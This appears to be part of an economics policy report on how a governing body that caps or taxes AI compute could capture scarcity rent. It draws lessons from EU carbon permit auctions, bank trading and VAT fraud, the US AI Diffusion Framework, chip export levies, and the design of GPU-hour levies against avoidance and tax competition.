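Suppose permits cost €20 a tonne, pass-through is 80%, and a gas plant that emits half a tonne per megawatt-hour sets the price. Electricity then costs €8 more per megawatt-hour. With free permits, the gas plant gains €8. If it has to buy them all, it pays €10 and loses €2. It would break even with a fifth of its permits free, provided it sold as much electricity as before. A nuclear plant gains €8 either way, because it doesn't need permits.

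An auction therefore recovers the value of the permits but not the nuclear plant's gain. The same could happen with compute if permits covered GPU-hours and some chips were much faster than others. Suppose a few chips in the invented example are twice as fast as the rest. An hour on one of them rents for $4 before the cap and $12 under it. That hour still needs only one $4 permit, so the owner keeps $8, which is $4 more than before, even though the governing body has auctioned every permit. The owner would keep that gain until competitors obtained similar chips. A cap in FLOP would remove it, because the faster chip would need twice as many permits.

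The power companies' behaviour is strong evidence that sellers charge customers for permits they got free, but the 80% figure is less useful for compute. Fabra and Reguant attribute the high pass-through partly to electricity customers, who barely respond to price in the short run and so gave companies little reason to cut their margins. Power companies could also change their bids often and easily, whereas a cloud provider with a three-year contract might have to wait until it expired to raise its price.

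### The move to auctions

Most power companies in the EU have had to buy their permits since 2013. In 2025 the EU's common auction platform sold 589 million permits for €43.2 billion, according to ESMA's *EU carbon markets 2026* (2026). Public authorities gave away another 492 million, worth about €36 billion at the year's average price of €74, so they collected a little over half the value of the permits they issued.

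The free permits go mainly to industries that might otherwise move abroad. Some of their value may be a windfall and some may offset real losses, because a manufacturer can't easily raise its prices when foreign competitors pay nothing for carbon. Free permits are also hard to end. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed keeping them for longer, on condition that companies plan investments, according to Dwyer's *Q&A* (2026) for the climate news site Carbon Brief. Bornstein and Bedi want AI allowances to be free because of a similar concern about foreign competition, which has some force if a cap covers only one country.

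More than 10,000 installations need permits, but only 47 bidders took part in the auctions in 2025. Companies with no emissions to cover under the scheme bought 77% of the permits, though many of these companies were affiliates of polluters or were buying on their behalf.

The auction revenue suggests that any discount from having so few bidders was small. The auctions raised an average of about €73.30 a permit, roughly 1% below the average market price. If the whole difference was a discount, the bidders gained about €0.4 billion. The gain may have been smaller, because the average auction price also depends on how many permits were on sale when prices were high or low. The comparison can't rule out that large buyers kept the market price itself down.

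The auctions also drew an average of 24 bidders each, who together asked for 68% more permits than were available. Permits trade all day outside the auctions too, so anyone who sees them selling cheaply at auction can profit by bidding.

### What banks and funds earn

Trading in EU carbon permits came to €777 billion in 2025, about eighteen times the auction revenue. That total counts a permit each time someone trades it, including through futures and options, so it is a poor guide to what traders earn. If intermediaries had earned one cent on every tonne traded, they would have made €138 million.

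Cludius and Betz, in *The Role of Banks in EU Emissions Trading*, used the EU's record of permit transfers and interviewed five current and former employees of banks and power companies. They found that the share of transfers involving a bank rose from 10% in 2005 to 31% in 2013. The transfer records contain no prices or profits, but the interviewees explained how banks make money.

One way banks trade permits is to buy and hold them while selling futures to power companies. A power company that has already agreed to sell next year's electricity wants to fix the cost of its permits too, but may not want to pay for them a year early. A bank can borrow more cheaply, so it buys the permits now and delivers them later.

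*Cap and Trade with Imperfect Hedging* (Biais, Hombert and colleagues, 2026) estimates what this trade pays. After allowing for interest, futures for December delivery cost 0.41% more on average than permits for immediate delivery. The difference is about 0.8% early in the year, when December is far off.

In 2025 banks and investment firms had on average sold futures and other derivatives for 423 million more permits than they had bought, according to ESMA. If they held permits to cover that whole position for a year and earned 0.8% of the €74 price, they made about €250 million, or 0.6% of the auction revenue. The true total could be several times higher, because the 0.8% comes from earlier years and this rough estimate leaves out trading profits and fees, but it would still be small next to what the public collected.

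Part of the €250 million compensates banks for the capital they tie up. Biais and colleagues think the price difference persists because neither side can borrow freely. In their sample of 966 polluting companies, those with less equity held fewer permits, bought them later in the year, and relied more on futures. Companies whose ratio of equity to assets was 24 percentage points lower bought their permits twelve days later on average.

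A compute startup could have the same difficulty. Suppose the governing body in the invented example auctions permits a year before anyone can use them, and everyone expects them to be worth $4 each by then. A startup that borrows at 12% would pay at most $3.57, while a bank that borrows at 5% would pay $3.81. The auction raises $22.9 billion if banks compete and $21.4 billion if only startups bid. If the banks stay out and a single large cloud company with cheap credit takes part, that company can buy permits for little more than $3.57 and keep most of the difference as rent.

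Biais and colleagues recommend that governments sell each period's permits during that period, so that companies don't have to pay for them far in advance. This would also reduce what anyone could earn from access to cheap credit.

Banks also earned money from the carbon scheme by arranging swaps. From 2008, a company could use a limited number of cheaper credits from climate projects abroad in place of EU permits, so it could swap permits for credits and keep the price difference at almost no risk. In Germany, mostly large companies took part, while smaller ones wanted a bigger price difference to make the swap worth the trouble. A compute treaty that let firms use a limited number of cheaper permits from another country would create a similar opportunity, and large companies would probably be the first to take it.

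### Whether financial firms help or distort the market

The carbon market has few natural sellers of futures. In the oil market, producers want protection against a fall in the price and airlines want protection against a rise, so both gain from fixing a price in advance. The government is the original seller of carbon permits and doesn't need that protection, while most companies that need permits fear a rise. Cludius and Betz found that banks sold the futures instead. The governing body would also be the only original seller of compute permits, so developers that wanted to fix their costs would probably need to buy futures from banks or traders.

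Small companies also benefit from intermediaries. Of the 4,783 companies Cludius and Betz studied in the market's first years, 19% sold permits to a broker or trader, 9% to a bank and 5% on an exchange. Small companies were especially likely to sell to brokers, and banks collected spare permits from small clients to bring them to market. Without this help, some of those permits might have gone unused. ESMA says many companies stay out of the auctions because they lack the expertise or don't need permits often enough.

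The case against financial firms is mostly about harm they could cause. Simon Quemin and Michael Pahle accept that these firms do several necessary jobs, but argue in *Financials threaten to undermine the functioning of emissions markets* (2022) that too much speculation could undermine the market. Tighter limits increase the danger because speculators want to own something that is sure to become scarcer. Regulators also lack good tools for telling harmful trading from useful trading. Quemin and Pahle propose some early tests and apply them to the EU market. Pahle argues in *Climate policy*, a statement from PIK, the research institute where he works, for better monitoring before a problem develops and for an authority that could curb speculation if the evidence justified it.

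Recent prices show why regulators find this difficult. The permit price rose from less than €60 in April 2025 to €90 in January 2026, then fell to €64 in March. Investment funds increased their bets on a rise during 2025 and cut them sharply as the price fell. They may have pushed the price up and down, or may have been reacting to the same news as everyone else. ESMA links the rise to expectations of a smaller permit supply, and the fall to the coming review of the scheme and high energy prices. Funds held only 9% of derivative positions in 2025, so they are unlikely to have caused the whole swing. But a small group can have a large effect on the price if most other owners don't want to trade.

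A fund that bought in April and sold in January made more than €30 a permit, and one that bought in January and sold in March lost about €26. These price swings didn't change what the government had already received, but they could affect later auctions. A speculative boom would raise both the price polluters paid and government revenue, and a crash would lower both. With compute, a crash in the permit price wouldn't loosen the cap, but it could ruin a startup that had borrowed to buy permits near the peak.

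The clearest harm in the carbon market came from fraud. Between 2008 and 2010, criminals bought permits free of value-added tax in one country, charged the tax when they sold them in another, and disappeared without paying it to the government. In 2009 Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated the loss at about €5 billion. That is around twenty times the rough estimate above of what banks earn in a year from holding permits. Permits suited the fraud because traders could move them between countries in seconds. Transfers reached 14.7 billion permits in the 2009 compliance year and fell to 6.6 billion in the next, when authorities largely stopped the fraud. Compute permits would be just as easy to move, so the tax rules for trading them would matter from the first day.

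In a study for the European Parliament, Cludius, Galster and colleagues (2022) recommend closer monitoring and better data, and leave open whether further limits on traders will be needed. Some governments have been more cautious. South Korea, for example, was reluctant to let outsiders into its carbon market. The European evidence so far favours admitting traders under supervision, since their known earnings are small and companies use the services they provide. It gives less support for admitting them to a new compute market, where trading would be thin and one fund could own a large share of the permits.

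### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could import. The rule placed few restrictions on the United States and eighteen close allies, and almost completely excluded China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes. Most of the remaining countries, about 120, could each import chips equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s in total from 2025 to 2027. A government that signed a security agreement with the United States could double its limit. Customers could also order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without using any of their country's allowance.

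Large cloud companies could avoid the country limits. A company based in the United States or one of the eighteen allies could apply to become a "universal validated end user". If it met security standards, it could build data centres in most of the restricted countries without a separate licence for each shipment. It could put up to 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied group, with no more than 7% in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Companies from the restricted countries could apply for an allowance equivalent to up to 320,000 H100s over two years, but they could not expand across borders in the same way.

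The rule therefore gave some intermediaries a valuable right without charging for it. To see what that right could be worth, suppose the invented example is set in one restricted country where local clouds have chips for only 2 billion hours and one foreign cloud company is exempt from the limit. The foreign company earns the most by renting out 4 billion hours at $6 each. Total use is 6 billion hours, as under the original cap, and the rent is again $24 billion. The exempt company keeps $16 billion, local clouds keep $8 billion, and neither government receives anything.

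The result depends on how many companies have the exemption. If three exempt companies compete as the three Cournot clouds did earlier, the price falls to $4. The exempt companies earn $12 billion between them, and local clouds earn $4 billion. With strong competition, the price falls back to $2, and both the rent and the limit on compute disappear unless the exempt companies reach their own 7% limits. The real rule would probably have admitted several large American companies, so the single-company case is extreme.

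Amazon, Google and Microsoft looked like obvious candidates for the special status, but in February 2025 Microsoft publicly urged the Trump administration to change the rule, warning that the limits would push countries towards Chinese suppliers. A company can oppose a quota that favours it over local rivals if it expects to lose more from slower growth or angry foreign governments than it gains.

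These predictions can't be tested, because the country limits never restricted anyone's imports and so left no rental prices or profits to study. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The rule does show that a government can favour large cloud companies for reasons other than lobbying, since a few big companies are easier to inspect than thousands of small ones. The body in charge of a compute cap would have the same reason to favour them, but it could still charge them, for example by auctioning permits to every company that passed the inspection.

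### The US share of chip sales to China

A few months later, the US government began asking for a percentage of certain chip sales to China. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from selling Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 there, in return for export licences. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, and that the government would take 25%.

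The 15% share had a weak legal basis. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and export control law forbids fees for licence applications. Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that officials expected to receive 15% or more, but the government hadn't issued a regulation requiring it.

The 25% share instead took the form of a tariff, which Trump imposed in January 2026 on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200 and the MI308, under a law that allows tariffs for national security. Chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses were exempt. Taiwan makes most of these chips, but a new licensing rule required testing in the United States before they could go to China, so the government could charge the tariff when they arrived for testing. The rule also capped a company's shipments of a chip to China at half the amount it sold to American customers.

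At first there was little revenue to share. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the three months to late October 2025, and AMD sold about $390 million of MI308s to China in the last three months of the year. If both companies paid the full 15% on those sales, the government received about $66 million. In February 2026 Nvidia said it had not yet earned anything from H200 sales to China under the new licences and didn't know whether China would let the chips in. Revenue from a levy depends on customers buying, which the government couldn't compel and China had its own reasons to discourage.

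The rules combine a limit with a percentage charge, so they show how a levy can recover part of the rent from a quota. Suppose cloud providers in the invented example receive free permits for 6 billion hours and then owe 25% of their revenue. The price stays at $6 an hour, because providers still earn more than their costs and can't supply more hours. The governing body collects $1.50 an hour, or $9 billion, and the providers keep $15 billion of the rent. At 15%, it would collect $5.4 billion. Without the limit, a 25% charge in a competitive market would raise the price only from $2 to about $2.67 and cut use by 7%.

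Nvidia isn't a competitive supplier, though, and a percentage charge affects a seller with a large margin differently. Suppose one company supplies all the compute in the invented example, and there is no cap. It charges $7 an hour and makes a profit of $25 billion. If it has to hand over 25% of its revenue, it raises the price to only $7.33, and the governing body collects about $8.6 billion, mostly out of the company's profit. A fixed levy of about $2.19 an hour would raise the same amount but push the price up to about $8.10.

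The difference arises because a company that pays a percentage hands over a quarter of any price increase, so it gains less from raising the price. A percentage charge is therefore a good way to take money from a dominant seller but a poor way to reduce the use of compute. A governing body that wanted both could cap the amount of compute and charge a percentage to recover some of the seller's profit.

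### Which findings carry over to compute

The finding most likely to hold for compute is that companies charge customers for permits they received free. Theory predicts this and Spanish power companies' bids confirm it, though long fixed-price contracts could delay the effect. We can't infer the size of the price increase for compute from earlier quotas, because no one has measured how developers would respond to a compute price several times higher than today's.

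Europe's auctions are also good evidence that a governing body could collect most of the value of its permits. They work even though ten bidders buy nearly all the permits, but those bidders compete to supply thousands of polluters and know the market price throughout the day. A cap on frontier training might leave only five or six developers and their cloud providers in the market. The governing body would then need a minimum price, and outside bidders would probably help less because they would have few customers to resell to.

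Compute brokers would probably earn little, like banks in the carbon market, because both deal in a standard permit that customers could buy from someone else. The comparison is much less useful for Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which a large developer can't replace as easily as a broker. Hong Kong's exporters and their American customers are a better guide for these companies. Large buyers and sellers there seem to have divided the rent through the price of the goods, so a regulator watching only the licence market would have missed it.

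## Rules that decide whether the governing body is paid

A governing body that limits compute can keep more of the scarcity rent by setting rules on who pays, how compute is counted and what firms may do with their permits. But most of these rules have a cost, and a few would cost far more than they recovered.

### Who has to pay

If chip makers had to pay, the governing body would have very few firms to watch. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods covered by international nuclear export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

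But a chip maker sells each chip once and doesn't know how the buyer will use it. To match a $4 levy on every hour of a chip that runs nonstop for four years, the governing body would have to charge about $140,000 on a chip that costs around $30,000. A weather service would pay as much as a frontier developer for the same chip. Chips sold before the charge began would escape it. As they wore out, compute would become scarcer and its price would climb towards $6 an hour, so the owners of the remaining chips would keep up to $4 an hour.

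The owner of a data centre is easy to find, because the building can't move and uses a lot of electricity. But some owners only rent out space, power and cooling, and know little about what the chips inside are used for.

Cloud providers know much more. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, found that providers already record which chips a customer rents and for how long, for billing. Customers can't easily falsify these records. Providers also track power use and network traffic, and some measure how busy each chip is. They normally can't see a customer's code or data.

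A provider can count GPU-hours directly from these records, but it has to estimate FLOP. The simplest method multiplies a chip's top speed by the hours of use and by the fraction of that speed the chip is assumed to average. Heim and colleagues calculate that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 60,000 H100s ninety days if the chips averaged 34% of their top speed. That is 130 million GPU-hours, almost five times what the draft treaty's rate of 2,700 hours for 10²² FLOP implies. A levy on hours would leave much less to dispute than a levy on FLOP, which would give developers a reason to argue for the lowest plausible estimate.

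Developers that train on their own group's chips are harder to charge. At the end of 2025, they accounted for just over half of the compute used by the five leading developers. A levy per hour can cover them even though their internal use has no market price, but the company that counts the hours also owes the levy. Heim and colleagues warn that a developer and a provider that belong to the same company, or work closely together, have a strong incentive to file false reports. They suggest direct inspections and a whistleblower scheme.

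*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes making cloud providers responsible for checking how many tokens an AI company sells. If a provider couldn't verify the count, the company would pay a standard rate based on average use. The governing body could adapt this rule to compute by assuming that every chip ran all year unless its owner proved otherwise. Without that proof, a company with 100,000 chips would owe $3.5 billion at $4 per chip-hour, which would give it a good reason to keep reliable records.

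The best arrangement is probably to charge whoever operates the chips for every hour, including hours for its own use, and to require developers to file matching reports. An auditor could then investigate any differences. The main drawback is that more people would see commercially sensitive information about who is training what.

### Counting the hours

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for laws that apply once a model's development passes a certain threshold. The most important is to count all the compute that contributed to the model, including work the developer later discarded. Otherwise a developer could hide most of its compute through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. For example, the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the cost of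 training its teacher, DeepSeek-R1.

A levy on every hour doesn't need this principle, because the developer has already paid for the teacher's hours and counting them again would charge for them twice. Distillation helps a developer avoid the levy only if nobody paid it on the teacher's hours, perhaps because another company trained the teacher abroad. Under permits for high-stakes training runs, such as those Christoph proposes, the regulator would still have to decide which hours belong to which run.

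Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, so that the rules don't discourage it. They would require developers to justify each exemption in an itemised report. With a levy of $4 an hour, a developer that passed off 100 million hours of ordinary research as safety work would save $400 million. Alternatively, the governing body could charge for all research and give grants for safety work, but officials would then have to choose which projects to support.

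Thresholds give developers a reason to split their work. If the levy applied only to runs of more than 100 million GPU-hours, a run of 120 million would owe $480 million. A developer that did half the training with one cloud provider and half with another might pay nothing. Casper and colleagues would prevent some of this splitting by treating companies in a formal partnership as a single developer. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers share information, although this could reveal trade secrets or break competition law.

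Heim and colleagues also argue that splitting a very large run would be difficult. Each new generation of models tends to need about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it. This difficulty helps a rule aimed at exceptional runs. But a run only slightly over the threshold can be split between two providers, and a levy gives developers a reason to split those runs too. Charging from the first hour would remove that incentive, but small developers would also have to pay.

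If the levy covers only training, a developer can also avoid it by reporting training as inference. The two usually look different from outside. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips work at a steady rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the internet. Heim and colleagues cite tests in which software used technical measurements to tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. They caution that real data centres are more varied and that even a 5% error rate may be too high. If errors exempted 5% of the taxable hours in the invented example, the governing body would lose $1.2 billion a year.

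Developers can disguise training by changing how it uses the chips, but this wastes some of the compute. Heim and colleagues think the losses might make many disguises too expensive, but they probably wouldn't if the levy were as high as $4 an hour. Hidden training would cost $2 an hour and taxed training $6, so a disguise would save money unless it wasted more than two-thirds of the compute. If it wasted 20%, the developer would pay $2.50 for work that would cost $6 with the levy. Even if auditors caught one case in four, the penalty would have to be at least $14 for each hour's worth of work to remove the incentive.

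Some cases are ambiguous even when the developer is honest. To train a model on its own answers, a developer must first generate them, which is technically inference but in practice part of training. Charging for all of a frontier developer's compute would avoid these disputes but also raise the price of AI services that may be harmless.

### Selling and trading permits

Under permits, the governing body also has to decide how often to hold auctions. The startup in the earlier example borrows at 12% and would bid $3.57 for a $4 permit a year ahead. It would bid $3.89 if it had to wait only three months. If such startups set the auction price, the shorter wait would raise the governing body's revenue by about $1.9 billion. Frequent auctions also give a cloud provider less time to profit from knowing its customers' plans. However, each auction is smaller, so a single large bidder can influence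 it more easily, and the same few companies may learn to keep their bids low.

A reserve price, below which the governing body refuses to sell, limits the damage. With a reserve of $3, even three providers that refused to compete would pay $18 billion for all 6 billion permits. If demand were so low that the permits would all sell only at $2 each, the reserve would leave a billion of them unsold. Users would lose compute worth $2.5 billion more than it cost to supply, though less training would also mean less harm. The governing body should normally cancel unsold permits, because companies that expect it to offer them again at a lower price have a reason to wait.

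Limiting how many permits one company may own can stop it from cornering the market, but a crude limit can do just as much harm. In the earlier example with a cloud company and its small rivals, each side should use 3 billion permits at a price of $4. If no company could own more than 2 billion, the rivals would have to buy the other 4 billion, and they would buy that many only at $2 per permit. The auction would raise $12 billion instead of $24 billion, and the market would lose $2 billion of value.

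A better rule would limit the permits a company holds beyond what it needs for its own use. A broker needs none for itself, so the limit could be strict for brokers without preventing a large developer from training. The governing body would have to count affiliates' permits together and treat permits a bank holds for a customer as the customer's. Otherwise a company could avoid the limit by spreading its permits across several names.

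Expiry dates stop companies from saving enough permits to cause a surge in compute use or control the price. But if every permit expired on 31 December, the price could collapse or soar in the last weeks of the year. Letting companies carry over up to 10% of each year's permits would reduce these swings and still limit the next year's total use to 6.6 billion hours.

Banning resale would cost much more than letting a broker take a spread. Suppose two equal groups of developers each buy 3 billion permits, and then an hour of compute turns out to be worth $2 more than expected to one group and $2 less to the other. Moving a billion permits between them would create $2 billion of value, of which a broker with a 20-cent spread would collect about $0.2 billion. A ban could waste even more under free allocation. If one group started with 5 billion permits and the other with 1 billion, the loss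 from stopping trade would be $8 billion.

Barring brokers and other non-users from the auctions could also reduce the governing body's revenue. If three cloud providers would otherwise buy all the permits at a reserve price of $1, competition from several traders that each needed a 20-cent margin would raise revenue from $6 billion to $22.8 billion. The reserve price would matter more in a market too small for traders to find other buyers.

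Public trade records make it harder for a company to sell permits at unusual prices unnoticed, as may have happened in Southern California. But if competitors can see who bought 500 million permits, they can guess that a large training run is coming. Companies colluding to keep prices high could also use the records to catch cheating. The governing body could publish prices and quantities immediately and names a year later, while keeping a complete record for itself. It would also need to see any compute contract tied to a permit sale, because a provider could report selling a $4 permit for $1 and charge the other $3 as storage.

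A governing body should therefore start with a reserve price and a limit on spare permits, and leave most trade unrestricted. A very small training market might justify stricter rules, because they would prevent little trade.

### Avoiding the levy

A levy doesn't create permits that anyone can resell, but an intermediary can make money by avoiding it. In the invented example, suppose one cloud provider finds a legal way to supply a billion hours without paying the $4. Most hours still carry the levy, so the market price remains $6, and the provider keeps $4 billion that would otherwise have gone to the governing body. It gains as much as it would from a billion free permits. A broker that knew where to find untaxed compute could demand part of this gain.

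If every provider can avoid the levy at a cost of $1 an hour in legal fees and inconvenience, competition brings the price down to $3 and users buy 9 billion hours. The governing body receives nothing, and the industry spends $9 billion on avoidance.

Companies can avoid some of the levy when its rate changes. If the governing body announces that the levy will rise from $4 to $6 in July, developers will move some training forward to June. Providers might also bill customers in June for July's compute. Charging the rate that applies when the chips run would prevent the early billing but not the early training. A published formula could adjust the rate for faster chips, so that companies couldn't reduce their bills by upgrading. The formula could start from total processing performance, which US export controls already use to rate chips.

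Casper and colleagues recommend reviewing accounting standards as often as every quarter, because the technology changes quickly. But frequent reviews give companies more chances to lobby. Faivre and Cen point out that AI companies have money and expertise, while the people who would benefit from the tax are scattered and less organised. They expect lobbying to produce narrow definitions, exemptions and credits. An exemption for university research could be especially costly if universities could run training for commercial developers.

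One solution is to charge everyone the levy and refund exempt users after an audit. The university would have to show who used the compute before getting its money back. If refunds took six months and an exempt lab borrowed at 12%, the wait would cost it about 23 cents an hour.

A levy based on price is also vulnerable to transfer pricing, in which companies in the same group choose the prices they charge each other. A 200% levy on an hour of compute priced at $2 raises $4. If a cloud company charges its own AI lab 50 cents, the levy falls to $1, and the group loses nothing from the lower price because it is paying itself. A tax on operators' receipts has the same weakness if the operator sells through a reseller in its own group. Tax officials could replace the internal price with a market price, but they would have to choose from several competing measures. A fixed levy per hour avoids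 that dispute because it doesn't depend on price.

Credits against other taxes, like the one in Alberta, can cancel the levy completely. If a provider owes $4 and can subtract the same $4 from its corporate tax bill, an hour still costs it only $2 to supply. If competing providers all have large enough tax bills, the price returns to $2 and use returns to 10 billion hours. The levy appears to raise $40 billion, but the government loses the same amount in corporate tax. If only established companies have enough taxable profit to use the credit, they gain an advantage over newer ones. Deducting the levy as an ordinary business expense is much safer, because the extra $4 of cost offsets the extra $4 of revenue, leaving taxable profit unchanged.

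### Compute and money that cross borders

A developer can train a model remotely in another country. In the invented example, suppose foreign cloud providers outside the scheme can supply up to 2 billion hours of compute a year at a cost of $3 an hour.

| Invented example, per year | $4 levy at home | Auction of 6 billion permits at home |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours used at home | 4 billion | 6 billion |
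| GPU-hours rented abroad | 2 billion | 2 billion |
| Price to users, per hour | $6 | $4 |
| Governing body receives | $16 billion | $12 billion |
| Foreign clouds keep | $6 billion | $2 billion |

With the levy, total use stays at 6 billion hours and the foreign clouds take a large share of the rent. With permits, the foreign compute comes on top of the cap, which makes permits less valuable. The governing body therefore loses more money with permits than with the levy, although the foreign clouds gain less.

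To prevent this, the governing body could charge developers according to where they are based rather than where the chips are. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) takes a similar approach. This US export rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts chip sales to overseas data centres that rent significant amounts of compute to companies from China, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes. Data centres and chip exporters must check who owns or controls their customers.

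The restriction applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 760 H100s. The rule adds together data centres that work as a single network, applies to subsidiaries based on their ultimate parent company, and covers chips whose owner later changes how it uses them. A compute levy would need similar provisions.

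The rule also shows where avoidance might begin. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves restricted customers from the rest. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for social media users, so companies have a reason to describe other work as recommender systems. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them. That threat would be less convincing from a small country with a compute levy.

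Countries may also compete for data centres by lowering their rates. Suppose two countries each charge $4 an hour, each host half of the training in the invented example and each collect $12 billion. Moving training to the other country costs developers an extra 50 cents an hour. If one country cuts its levy to $3.40, it attracts all the training and collects about $21.6 billion. The other now collects nothing and has to respond. Whenever both charge the same rate above about $1, either could raise more money by undercutting the other.

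A treaty could set a minimum rate and let a developer's home country collect any shortfall. If the minimum were $4 and the host charged only $1, the home country would charge the other $3. The developer would save nothing by training there, and the host would give up revenue. This requires the home country to be in the treaty, so developers might try to move their headquarters outside it.

Belfield suggests bringing more countries in by allowing only those with a certified system for regulating frontier AI to import advanced chips. Heim and colleagues consider a similar arrangement, but warn that it could hurt the US chip industry and would work only while the United States and its allies led in advanced chips. Powerful countries might also resist paying. Irwin and colleagues point out that the United States threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed digital services, and suggest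 that a large group of countries would be harder to intimidate.

Under tradeable permits, a member country can also profit from ignoring secret training by its own companies, because those companies then need fewer permits and the country can sell the spare ones abroad for $4 each. Under a levy, a country that doesn't enforce the rules only loses revenue. The treaty body could let importing countries refuse permits from members that fail inspections, but buyers would then have to worry about where each permit came from.

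The members also have to agree on who gets the money. If each country keeps the revenue from its own data centres, countries can again compete over rates, this time through subsidies. A country that receives $4 for every hour it hosts could return $1 to cloud providers through cheap electricity, which would reduce the effective levy to $3. The treaty would have to restrict such subsidies as well as the official rate.

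Sharing the money by population would give something to countries with few data centres, but it would weaken enforcement. If an audit cost $1 and recovered $4, a country entitled to 10% of the total would keep only 40 cents, so it wouldn't pay for the audit. If it could keep a quarter of what it collected before sharing the rest, it would receive $1.30 and the audit would be worthwhile. It would also have less reason to subsidise data centres than if it kept everything it collected.
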